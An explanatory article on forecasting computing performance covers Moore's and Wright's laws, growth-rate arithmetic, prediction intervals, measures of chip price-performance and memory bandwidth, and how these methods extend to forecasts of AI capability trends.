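# Forecasting Computing Performance by Extrapolation and Probability, and Applying the Methods to AI

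## What it means to forecast computing performance

Forecasting computing performance means estimating how fast, cheap or capable computers will be at some later date. Most forecasts start from a record of past improvement. Since about 1960 that improvement has been roughly exponential, meaning that performance has multiplied by about the same factor over equal periods. A forecaster can extend the record forward as a single line, or as a range of outcomes with a probability for each. An MIT News article on technology forecasting reported that such forecasts can help firms decide where to aim their research, investors find fast-growing sectors and regulators weigh the effects of a policy. More recently, forecasters have applied the same methods to artificial intelligence, whose progress has depended heavily on the supply of computing.

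### Moore's observation and what became of it

The best-known forecast of this kind began as an argument about cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which put many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that adding components to a simple circuit lowers the cost of each one, because the circuit costs about the same to make and package whatever it contains. But crowded circuits fail more often in manufacture, which raises the cost per component again. At any given time, therefore, a certain number of components gives the lowest cost for each. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling about once a year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

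Moore had little evidence for his forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. Half a century later, he told Courtland (2015), in *The Law That’s Not a Law*, that it had been "a wild extrapolation". One transistor in 1959, doubled sixteen times, gives 65,536 components in 1975. The forecast turned out well, and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology named it "Moore's law".

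*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), written when Moore was at Intel, attributes a factor of about 20 in the growth since 1959 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines. It attributes the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. It slowed almost immediately. Mollick (2006), a history of the law, traces the error to the charge-coupled device, a new type of memory chip. Moore had expected it to provide the last gains from cleverness, but it was too sensitive to natural background radiation. He therefore predicted the new growth rate correctly but overestimated the level, and a forecaster should distinguish errors in the rate from errors in the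 level.

The name is now used for much more than component counts. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Journalists often apply it to chip speed and quote a doubling every 18 months. MIT News mistakenly gives 18 months as the 1965 prediction. In 1997 Moore told Gibbs, in *Gordon E. Moore*, "I never said 18 months". The most general form of Moore's law, which matters most for forecasting, is the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls, or its performance rises, exponentially with time, at a rate that differs between technologies.

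Mollick argues that Moore's law looks like one accurate prediction because people kept revising it as the industry changed, and that they settled on the later pace only after the law was famous. Anyone can keep a forecast true by changing what it predicts, so a forecast that others can test needs a named quantity, a date and a number, all written down before the outcome is known.

### Logarithmic scales and growth rates

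On a graph with a linear vertical axis running to 65,000, Moore's component counts from before about 1970 all lie along the bottom. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Moore's 1965 graph used such a scale, with its vertical axis in powers of two.

Such a scale also turns exponential growth into a straight line. If a quantity starts at y₀ and multiplies by g every year, then after t years

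y(t) = y₀ · gᵗ, and so log y(t) = log y₀ + t · log g.

The second expression is the equation of a line whose slope is log g, which is why so much technology forecasting consists of fitting straight lines to logarithms. But a gap that looks trivial on a logarithmic plot may be a factor of three.

People express the same growth rate as an annual growth factor g, a doubling time of ln 2 / ln g years, or a gain of log₁₀ g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. If performance grows 41% a year, g is 1.41 and the doubling time is about 0.693 / 0.344, or two years. Ten years then contain five doublings, which multiply performance by 2⁵ = 32, or about one and a half orders of magnitude. Multiplying 41% by ten ignores compounding and gives only about a fivefold increase.

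| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 0.52 | about 145,000-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 0.30 | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months | 1.59-fold (59%) | 0.20 | 102-fold |
| 24 months | 1.41-fold (41%) | 0.15 | 32-fold |

Understating Moore's doubling time by six months therefore more than triples a ten-year forecast. The top row shows AI progress. For several years, the length of software task that AI systems could handle doubled about every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, which therefore rose from 3.3 to roughly 10.

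The word "rate" can also mislead, because it can refer to either yearly compounding or continuous growth. Mollick reports that the density of memory chips improved by 31% a year and doubled about every 26 months. These figures conflict if growth compounds yearly, since doubling at 31% a year takes about 31 months. They fit together if 31% is a continuous rate, meaning the yearly change in the natural logarithm. The doubling time is then 0.693 / 0.31 = 2.24 years, or about 27 months. A continuous rate of 31% is the same as ordinary growth of 36% a year.

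### Points, intervals and distributions

Moore's 65,000 was a point forecast, meaning a single number for a single date. His only allowance for error was a remark that the rate was "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term. Moore told Gibbs in 1997 that he had had no sense of how precise the figure was, and that its precision had not mattered for his argument. That seems right, because he wanted to persuade engineers that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap, and an error of a factor of two in either direction would not have changed that conclusion.

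Many decisions depend on how far off a forecast might be. Suppose a weather service plans to spend $40 million on a computer in four years, and its next model needs four times the speed that $40 million buys today. If that speed doubles every two years, the middle forecast is exactly a fourfold gain. A planner with only that number would approve the budget, even though a middle forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. To see how far short the machine might fall, the planner needs a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability.

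If the 80% interval runs from 3.5-fold to 4.6-fold, with a 10% probability on either side, a budget of $46 million has a 90% chance of buying enough speed. If the interval runs from twofold to eightfold, a 90% chance requires $80 million, even though the middle of the forecast is the same.

A full probability distribution gives the chance of every outcome, so each user can read off the part that matters to them. It also lets users calculate averages, which can differ from the result at the middle value. If speed per dollar is equally likely to grow twofold or eightfold, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is fourfold, at which a fixed job costs 25% of today's price. The average cost over the two cases is 31%, because slower growth raises the cost above 25% by more than faster growth lowers it. A common way to produce such a distribution is to model each year's progress as an average step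 plus a random shock with a permanent effect.

Governments face a similar problem when they divide money among competing energy technologies. In Hear This Idea's *Doyne Farmer on Complexity and Predicting Technological Progress*, the Oxford mathematician Doyne Farmer said they should back a few, with the number depending on how uncertain the technologies' prospects are. Funding all of them would leave each with too little of the investment it needs to get cheaper, while funding only the favourite would be reckless because it may disappoint. A government could rank the technologies using point forecasts, but to decide how many to fund, it would also need to know how uncertain those forecasts are.

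Forecasters also have to account for uncertainty about current performance. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, the ends of that interval are about two years of progress apart. A forecast that starts from this estimate includes that uncertainty in addition to any uncertainty about future progress.

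### Extrapolation, judgement and causal models

Instead of extending a trend line, a forecaster can ask people who know the technology. Farmer is sceptical of these experts because he thinks specialists tend to favour their own field. He said that many experts backed nuclear power over solar cells some fifteen years ago, although solar prices were plunging and nuclear prices were rising. In 2010 Farmer extended the solar trend and predicted that solar power would undercut coal by 2020, and he counts that forecast as a success. But one success is weak evidence, and one of his interviewers objected that the best human forecasters may do well because they consult the trend first.

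Chip engineers offer better evidence that expertise can mislead. Farmer recalled a designer who said that he and his colleagues had repeatedly felt "up against the wall", with no idea how to keep Moore's law going, until someone found a way. Moore likewise told Courtland that he could never see more than a couple of chip generations ahead, and that the apparent limits kept receding. The engineers knew the obstacles in detail but could not know which inventions would overcome them. The trend line already included the average effect of earlier unforeseen inventions.

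A causal model forecasts a trend by forecasting each of the factors that produce it. Moore's 1975 paper is an early example. Continued yearly doubling from 65,000 components would have meant about 67 million by 1985, but Moore looked at the sources of the growth, saw that one was running out, and predicted several million. His timing was still off because he made one wrong assumption about one kind of memory chip. Causal models of AI progress carry similar risks. METR's *Notes* include a model by Thomas Kwa, with only eight parameters, that puts the near-complete automation of AI research at around 2032. Any of those parameters could be wrong, but critics can check each one.

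These methods overlap in practice. Extrapolation requires someone to judge which trend to extend, and Moore's law also had a causal explanation. Moore told Gibbs that it was partly "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because chip firms knew they had to keep pace with it to remain competitive, so they spent what it took. Such spending can make a trend steadier than the technology alone would, for as long as the firms are willing and able to pay.

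### Two routes from computing to AI

Forecasts of AI use some additional terms. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A benchmark is a standard test of what AI systems can do. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text or code after this stage, so lower is better. The loss equals the logarithm of perplexity, another common measure.

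One way to forecast AI is to start with compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a simplified account in which a developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model, and then draws out the model's abilities with further training and prompting. A forecaster can follow the same steps, first multiplying chip speed per dollar by spending and running time to get training compute. More compute, together with better algorithms and data, lowers the model's loss, which should bring new abilities.

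The later links are the weak ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can help to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is harder to forecast which abilities will appear. OpenAI's models have begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics at recent levels of loss, and Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand that this would happen at those levels. Abilities can also improve while loss barely changes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributed almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training. The loss trend is also unsteady. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments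 to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

The other route skips the chain and plots capability scores against the dates of the models, then extends that line, much as Moore did with components. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart of task lengths with Moore's law for this reason. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this method because, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon learn to ace each new test, and scores on its harder replacement are not comparable. To address this, METR graded tasks by how long they take a human expert, which puts easy and hard tests on one scale.

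Whether AI progress appears to have sped up can depend on the metric. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three metrics but not on a fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that all such charts overstate what AI does in real workplaces, where tasks are messier, and cites usage data from inside OpenAI and Google. If Naam is right, a forecaster could extrapolate a chart's trend correctly and still misjudge what AI will be able to do at work.

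Neither route is clearly better. The compute route begins with decades of data in physical units, but each later step adds error. If two steps have independent errors, each a factor of two, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.7. The direct route has a single step, but its record covers only a few years and its units are harder to interpret. Agreement between the two routes is weaker evidence than it seems, because growing compute helped produce the rising scores, and a shortage of chips or money could slow both trends at once.

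## Choosing what to measure

The compute route starts from a record of hardware, and chip makers publish many figures that could be used for it. These figures grow at different rates, so the choice of figure partly determines the forecast.

### Six measures of a chip

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compares several measures for the same 47 chips that researchers commonly used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. The set includes graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once, and specialised AI chips such as Google's TPUs. One of these measures is peak speed, the maximum number of floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) that the maker lists on the chip's specification sheet, here for 32-bit numbers.

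| Quantity | Doubling time | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2.9 years | What a chip designer can plan to build |
| Clock speed | No significant growth | Whether a program whose steps must run in order will get faster |
| Peak FLOP/s | 2.3 years | How to compare chips, or where to set a legal limit on them |
| Achieved speed | Depends on the task | When a particular job will finish |
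| Peak FLOP/s per dollar | 2.1 years | What a fixed budget will buy |
| Peak FLOP/s per watt | 3.0 years | What a fixed power supply will run |

Over ten years, the transistor trend gives an 11-fold gain and the peak speed trend gives a 20-fold gain, so a forecaster who substitutes one for the other is off by almost a factor of two.

Clock speed is no longer the dependable measure it once seemed. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites figures from the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson: the speed of ordinary processors on a single sequence of instructions grew 52% a year in the 1980s but only 3% a year by 2018. Chips now get faster mainly by doing more things at once. This suits AI, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, but does little for programs in which each step depends on the result of the last.

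American export rules rely on peak speed because anyone can look it up. They restrict chips partly by "total processing performance", which is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Real programs fall well short of the peak. Epoch AI cites 20% to 70% of peak for training AI models and 5% to 20% for typical supercomputer work. A forecast of real performance from peak speed therefore gets the level wrong, and it gets the growth rate right only if the achieved share stays constant.

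Speed per watt matters most to a company that cannot get more electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading machines doubled every year, while their speed per watt rose by only 34% a year. At that rate, a data centre with a fixed power connection can increase its computing speed by only 34% a year. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now measures achieved work per megawatt by counting the AI agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. This is closer to what a company with limited power wants to know, but the benchmark is too new to have a trend.

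### How many bits

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Most software used 32-bit numbers for years, but AI models still work with less precise ones of 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed. In 2017, NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, also added "tensor cores", circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers. Epoch AI found that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores runs about eight times as fast, on average, as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. That gain equals three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the rate 32-bit speed has improved.

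A series that sticks to 32 bits therefore misses much of what AI developers gained. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses such a series and warns that speeds in practice may be higher. A series that switches to lower precision as it becomes available overstates the gain. The best-known case is "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang. One version compares a 2016 chip at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second with a 2024 chip at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a thousandfold gain in eight years and a doubling time of 0.8 years. The move from 16 bits to 4 accounts for about a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from a feature that skips zeros, which helps only when half of the numbers are zero in a regular pattern. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold and the doubling time is 1.1 years.

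Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object that Huang's law is of no use for prediction because the number of bits cannot keep falling. They are right that it cannot, since only two halvings take four bits down to one. A forecaster can avoid the problem by holding precision fixed, or by multiplying operations by bits, as the export rules do. However, a laboratory that can actually train in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles its speed, and the second method does not count that gain.

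### Whose price, in which dollars

The price in price-performance can be hard to establish, because NVIDIA usually announces no official price for its top datacentre chips and large customers negotiate. Del Sozzo and colleagues used release prices where they could find them and had to drop about a third of their chips from the per-dollar analysis.

Epoch AI's latest series instead estimates what buyers paid when each chip began shipping in volume, using reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders. Most chips keep one price for their whole life, so the series misses later discounts, but the price of NVIDIA's H100 line falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturers. That figure leaves out a profit margin like NVIDIA's, which makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they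 would be for an outside customer.

Adjusting for inflation raises the growth rate, because a dollar spent in 2023 was worth more than a dollar spent in 2025. Epoch AI's series grows 49% a year with the adjustment and 45% without it, which compounds over ten years to 54-fold and 41-fold. The appropriate rate depends on the budget. The lower rate suits a department whose budget is fixed in cash, and the higher rate suits one whose budget rises with prices. Our World in Data adjusts by American consumer prices, explaining that no price index exists for AI goods and that consumer prices at least reflect what else the money could have bought.

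All these series include the price of chips but leave out electricity and cooling. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, speed per watt has grown more slowly than speed per dollar, so the full cost of a computation has probably fallen more slowly than its hardware cost.

### The best chip, the typical chip or the average dollar

"The best chip" can mean different things. Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs took the chip with the most FLOP/s per dollar each month, while Del Sozzo and colleagues took the fastest chip each year, regardless of price. In the latter's data, the 16-bit speed of the fastest chips grew 69% a year, compared with 62% for all chips, but their prices grew 23% a year, compared with 15%. Per dollar, the fastest chips improved two to three percentage points a year more slowly. A forecast based on NVIDIA's flagship would therefore overstate what a fixed budget will buy.

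An average over released chips has another defect, which is that a chip almost nobody bought counts as much as one that filled whole data centres. In August 2026 Somala, of Epoch AI, published a series that weights chips by spending. For each quarter it divides the performance of all chips sold by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

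where i runs over the types of chip, and performance is peak operations per second times bits. In the last quarter of 2024, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.7 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. But Google spent only about $0.7 billion on it, while buyers spent $19.6 billion on the H100 and its successor, the H200, which offered 0.9 times as much. A plain average over the six categories of chip in that quarter's data gives 2.4. Weighting by spending gives 1.3.

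The weighted figure can rise because buyers switch to better chips, even if no chip improves. Whether to count that rise depends on the question. In 2022 Epoch AI found that the GPUs used in machine learning had improved faster than GPUs in general, and suspected that laboratories had started buying better ones. It therefore did not treat the faster rate as the underlying rate of hardware progress. But someone forecasting how much computing the industry will get for its money would want to include the switch to better chips, at least until most buyers have made it.

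### Rival estimates and what they imply

Differences in what is measured explain much of the disagreement among published estimates. Before 2022, estimates of the doubling time for GPU price-performance ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. In one study, Bergal estimated 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for a fast form of 16-bit arithmetic, though Epoch AI noted that the 1.8-year figure rested on only nine data points.

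| Series | What it covers | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2022, best value each month | 57 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 2.95 years | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 2.46 years | 17-fold |
| Epoch AI 2022, machine learning | 26 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 2.07 years | 28-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | NVIDIA datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 2.5 years | 15-fold |
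| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | NVIDIA datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 2.0 years | 31-fold |
| Epoch AI 2026, weighted by spending | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025, adjusted for bits | 1.7 years | 59-fold |

Suppose a job needs $60 million of chips today. In ten years, the same job would need about $1 million of chips if the doubling time is 1.7 years, $2 million if it is 2.07 years, and $6 million if it is 2.95 years. (The 1.7-year doubling time is rounded and gives 59-fold growth over the decade. Growth of exactly 49% a year gives 54-fold.) The choice of series changes the forecast nearly sixfold. Part of that gap reflects the different years the series cover, but the 2.07-year and 2.95-year doubling times come from the same dataset and still give forecasts almost a factor of three apart.

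The published error margins do not cover this. For the best-value GPUs, the 95% confidence interval on the doubling time runs from 2.54 to 3.52 years, which gives growth of 7-fold to 15-fold over the decade. Both of the other forecasts lie far outside that range. The interval accounts for scatter around one trend line but not for the choice of trend line. The three groups in the 2022 study also differ less clearly than their central estimates suggest, because the interval for machine-learning GPUs, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes the doubling time for all GPUs. Epoch AI settled on about 2.5 years and called anything below two years implausible. Its spending-weighted figure is now 1.7 years, though that figure measures something different.

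Del Sozzo and colleagues also disagree with Epoch AI's later work. They analysed 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs and found that peak 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, where Epoch AI had found 36%. Epoch AI's sample covered about 170 devices from several makers, many of them seldom used for AI. It also fitted separate trends to ordinary cores and tensor cores, while Del Sozzo and colleagues used ordinary cores for older chips and tensor cores once they became available. They argue that a single series should include both because the two kinds of core share limited space on the chip. This is a reasonable way to describe past growth, since users did gain the extra speed. But 16-bit hardware and tensor cores raised 16-bit speed about tenfold, which over 18 years amounts to almost 14% a year. Anyone who extends the 62% trend is assuming that engineers will keep finding improvements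 of that size. The two estimates are closer for speed per dollar, at 41% against 30%, and almost equal for 32-bit arithmetic, at 31% against 30%.

The spending-weighted series has the most relevant definition for AI budgets but the least data. Its 90% interval for annual growth runs from 36% to 66%, but its 12 quarters contain essentially one event, the move to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Price-performance grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers made that move. Quarters within one chip generation resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the interval. A longer comparison gives some support, although it covers only two chips. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. Over roughly nine years, that is also a doubling about every 1.7 years. Even this rate explains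 only part of the growth in the computing used to train leading models, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at fivefold a year.

### When memory sets the pace

Memory bandwidth, the rate in bytes per second at which memory supplies data to a processor, limits how fast the processor can calculate. It matters most when a language model writes its answer, because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each one. HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* explains that this stage depends strictly on bandwidth, whereas extra arithmetic speed helps with reading the user's prompt.

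An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can read only about 3.3 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it must perform about 300 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. Generating text for a single user takes only about one operation per byte, because each two-byte parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The chip then runs at about a third of one percent of its peak. Operators increase this by serving many users together, so that the chip uses each parameter for many users every time it reads it, but each user's conversation also takes up memory.

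Bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. Over ten years, bandwidth would grow less than 8-fold and peak speed 127-fold. A forecaster who applied the peak-speed figure to a job that depends entirely on bandwidth would overestimate the gain by a factor of about 17. The gap is wider per dollar, because bandwidth per dollar grew only about 8% a year, doubling in nine years.

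Peak speed can also understate progress. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the work, the year ended in the second quarter of 2026 and most of the difference came from Blackwell. One GB300 equals eight H200s by the index, but the next step, to NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, is only a 2.2-fold gain, so 4.6-fold a year would be a poor rate to extrapolate. The index also only estimates performance. When Epoch AI checked it by running the AI model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

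Buyers can partly make up for slow chips by buying more of them. Epoch AI found that the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 was growing 4.1-fold a year, far faster than bandwidth per chip. This has raised memory's share of the cost of chip components from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025, so forecasting AI computing costs increasingly requires forecasting memory prices.

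### A checklist for judging a data series

- Write down the decision first, then check that the series uses its unit. A buyer short of power needs speed per watt, and one with a deadline needs achieved speed.
- Find out whether precision changes along the way. If it does, work out how much of the growth came from using fewer bits.
- Ask who could actually buy at the stated prices, and whether the dollars are adjusted for inflation.
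- Look at which chips are missing. Expensive chips with secret prices drop out easily, and a list of "chips used for AI" contains only those that buyers chose.
- Check whether a chip's weight depends on its sales. Sales also run ahead of use, because some chips wait months for a data centre.
- Count product generations instead of data points, and refit the trend without its largest jump.
- Identify the part of the system that would slow the job down first, and see how fast that part has been improving.
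- Repeat the forecast with a second reasonable series. If the answers differ by more than the published error margin, widen the margin.

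## Choosing the curve to extrapolate

A forecaster with a good data series still has to decide which kind of curve to extend it with. Several curves can fit the same past data almost equally well but give very different forecasts. They are also based on different ideas about why technology improves, so they imply different changes in chip prices if investment suddenly surged or stopped.

### Time, experience and scale

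Most of the candidates are formulas for the cost of one unit, such as one transistor. Let y be the unit cost in inflation-adjusted dollars, t the time in years, q the number of units made in a year, and x the cumulative production, meaning the number ever made. In the general form of Moore's law, cost depends on time alone:

y = B · e^(−mt),

where B sets the level and m is the continuous yearly rate of decline. With m = 0.35, cost halves about every two years.

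Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on cumulative production:

y = B · x^(−w).

Every doubling of x then multiplies cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts cost by 20%, which is about what the early studies found. The usual explanation is that people get better at making something as they make more of it, so economists often call x "experience".

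Other researchers proposed curves with different variables. Goddard argued in 1982 that costs fall because of economies of scale, which depend on annual rather than cumulative production. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined annual and cumulative production, while the economist William Nordhaus combined cumulative production with time.

| Law | Unit cost | What lowers cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | B · e^(−mt) | The passage of time |
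| Wright | B · x^(−w) | Cumulative production |
| Goddard | B · q^(−s) | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | B · q^(−s) · (x − q)^(−w) | Annual production and earlier production |
| Nordhaus | B · e^(−mt) · x^(−w) | Time and cumulative production |

Moore's law has a practical advantage because the forecaster needs only a date to predict cost. All the other curves require a forecast of production.

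### Why time and production fit equally well

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that Moore's law and Wright's law become the same law when production grows steadily. Suppose annual production grows at a continuous rate g, so that q = q₀ · e^(gt). Adding up all past production gives

x = (q₀ / g) · e^(gt),

so cumulative production grows at the same rate as annual production. Putting this into Wright's law gives

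y = B · (q₀ / g)^(−w) · e^(−wgt).

Everything before the last factor is constant, so cost falls exponentially with time at the rate m = wg. The same substitution turns Goddard's law into an exponential with m = sg.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w, g and m separately for 51 products and technologies. Five of them show how closely the identity holds:

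| Technology | Growth of cumulative production (g) | Wright's exponent (w) | w × g | Measured rate of cost decline (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.582 | 0.849 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.634 | 0.680 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Hard disks | 0.608 | 0.911 | 0.554 | 0.593 |
| Solar modules | 0.318 | 0.380 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Wind turbines | 0.357 | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.038 |

The match is worst for wind turbines, whose production grew very unevenly. But even uneven production usually gives a fairly smooth cumulative total, because one good or bad year changes a large total only slightly. For ethylene, the yearly growth of production had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, but the yearly growth of cumulative production had a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points. When cumulative production grows this steadily, a record of costs contains almost no information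 about whether time or experience lowered them.

The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose that transistor makers began making the same number every year. After long growth at 0.582 a year, cumulative production equals about 1.7 years of current output. Ten flat years would raise it to 11.7 years of output, which is 6.8 times as much. Cost would fall only 5-fold over the decade under Wright's law, 145-fold under Moore's law, as before, and not at all under Goddard's law. If production growth doubled instead, cost would soon fall about twice as fast under Wright's law and no faster under Moore's. Wright's law therefore forecasts a faster fall in chip prices than Moore's during a boom in the building of AI data centres, and a slower fall if the boom ends.

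### Testing the laws on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, made the first rigorous comparison of these laws. They gathered yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. They tested the laws by hindcasting, which means forecasting from past dates with only the data available then. For each starting year, they fitted every law to the earlier data, forecast the later costs, and recorded each forecast's error as the logarithm of the ratio between the actual cost and the forecast. This produced 37,745 errors.

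Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's was close behind, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's law was worse over short periods, which suggests that past production matters as well as current scale. The law of Sinclair and colleagues was worse over long periods, probably because its extra parameter fitted noise. Nordhaus's combination fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the ranking. Sahal's result explains the erratic forecasts. If time and cumulative production rise together, we cannot tell from the data how much each contributed, and a small change in the data can change the estimate greatly.

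Forecast errors grew with the horizon at almost the same pace for every law. The abstract gives this pace as 2.5% a year, which refers to the square root of the error in the base-10 logarithm. That root started at about 0.17 and rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead, reaching about 0.42 at ten years. Its square is 0.18, and 10^0.18 is 1.5, so a typical ten-year forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. At twenty years the factor was nearly 3. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology has been than from choosing the right law.

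Wright's law's narrow win is also less useful than it looks, because the test scored its forecasts using the production levels that actually occurred, which no forecaster knows in advance. Lafond and colleagues also used actual production levels when they tested Wright's law on 51 technologies, and they found it only slightly better than Moore's law. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. For forecasts that assume business as usual, Lafond and colleagues recommend Moore's law because it is simpler and almost as accurate.

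Neither test covers the cases where the choice matters most, because production in these databases mostly grew exponentially and rarely fell much. The technologies are also not a random sample, since researchers had already published cost records for them, and failed technologies are less likely to have ten years of data.

### Does production cause cost to fall?

A forecaster who expects a surge or a halt in production needs to know whether production causes cost to fall. A correlation between the two is not enough to show this, because lower prices also increase sales. Suppose that cost falls 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, that demand grows 10% a year by itself, and that each 1% cut in price adds 1% to sales. Production then grows 20% a year. Fitting Wright's law to these figures gives w = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, which implies that each doubling of production cuts cost by 29%.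 But production has no effect on cost in this example, so a government that paid for extra production would not make the product any cheaper.

American military production in the Second World War offers a way round the problem, because it rose and fell with the needs of the battlefield, not the cost of weapons. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines this production. For example, Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output reached 400 a month by September but had dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car nevertheless kept falling more or less continuously, and they lay close to a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales against the number of cars built so far. This supports Wright over Goddard, since costs should have risen under Goddard's law when output dropped.

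The study then separated the effect of experience from a steady time trend in three datasets:

| Data | Cut in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the total decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven categories of supplies | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time thus mattered about equally, and the current month's output had almost no effect once the study accounted for both. The evidence that production lowers costs is strongest for labour hours. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when each category had its own time trend, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect. Effects also varied widely between products.

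The effect of "time" in this study may include wartime research, for which the study had no product-level data. Some of that research was a response to military demand, so the effect doesn't measure only progress that would have happened without the war. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs in bulk, whereas chip makers bring out a new design every year or two. The even split is a rough guide for chips, but it is better than assuming all of the decline has one cause. In the transistor example, it gives a 27-fold fall in cost over ten years of flat production, compared with 5-fold under Wright's law and 145-fold under Moore's.

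### Has computing improved faster than exponentially?

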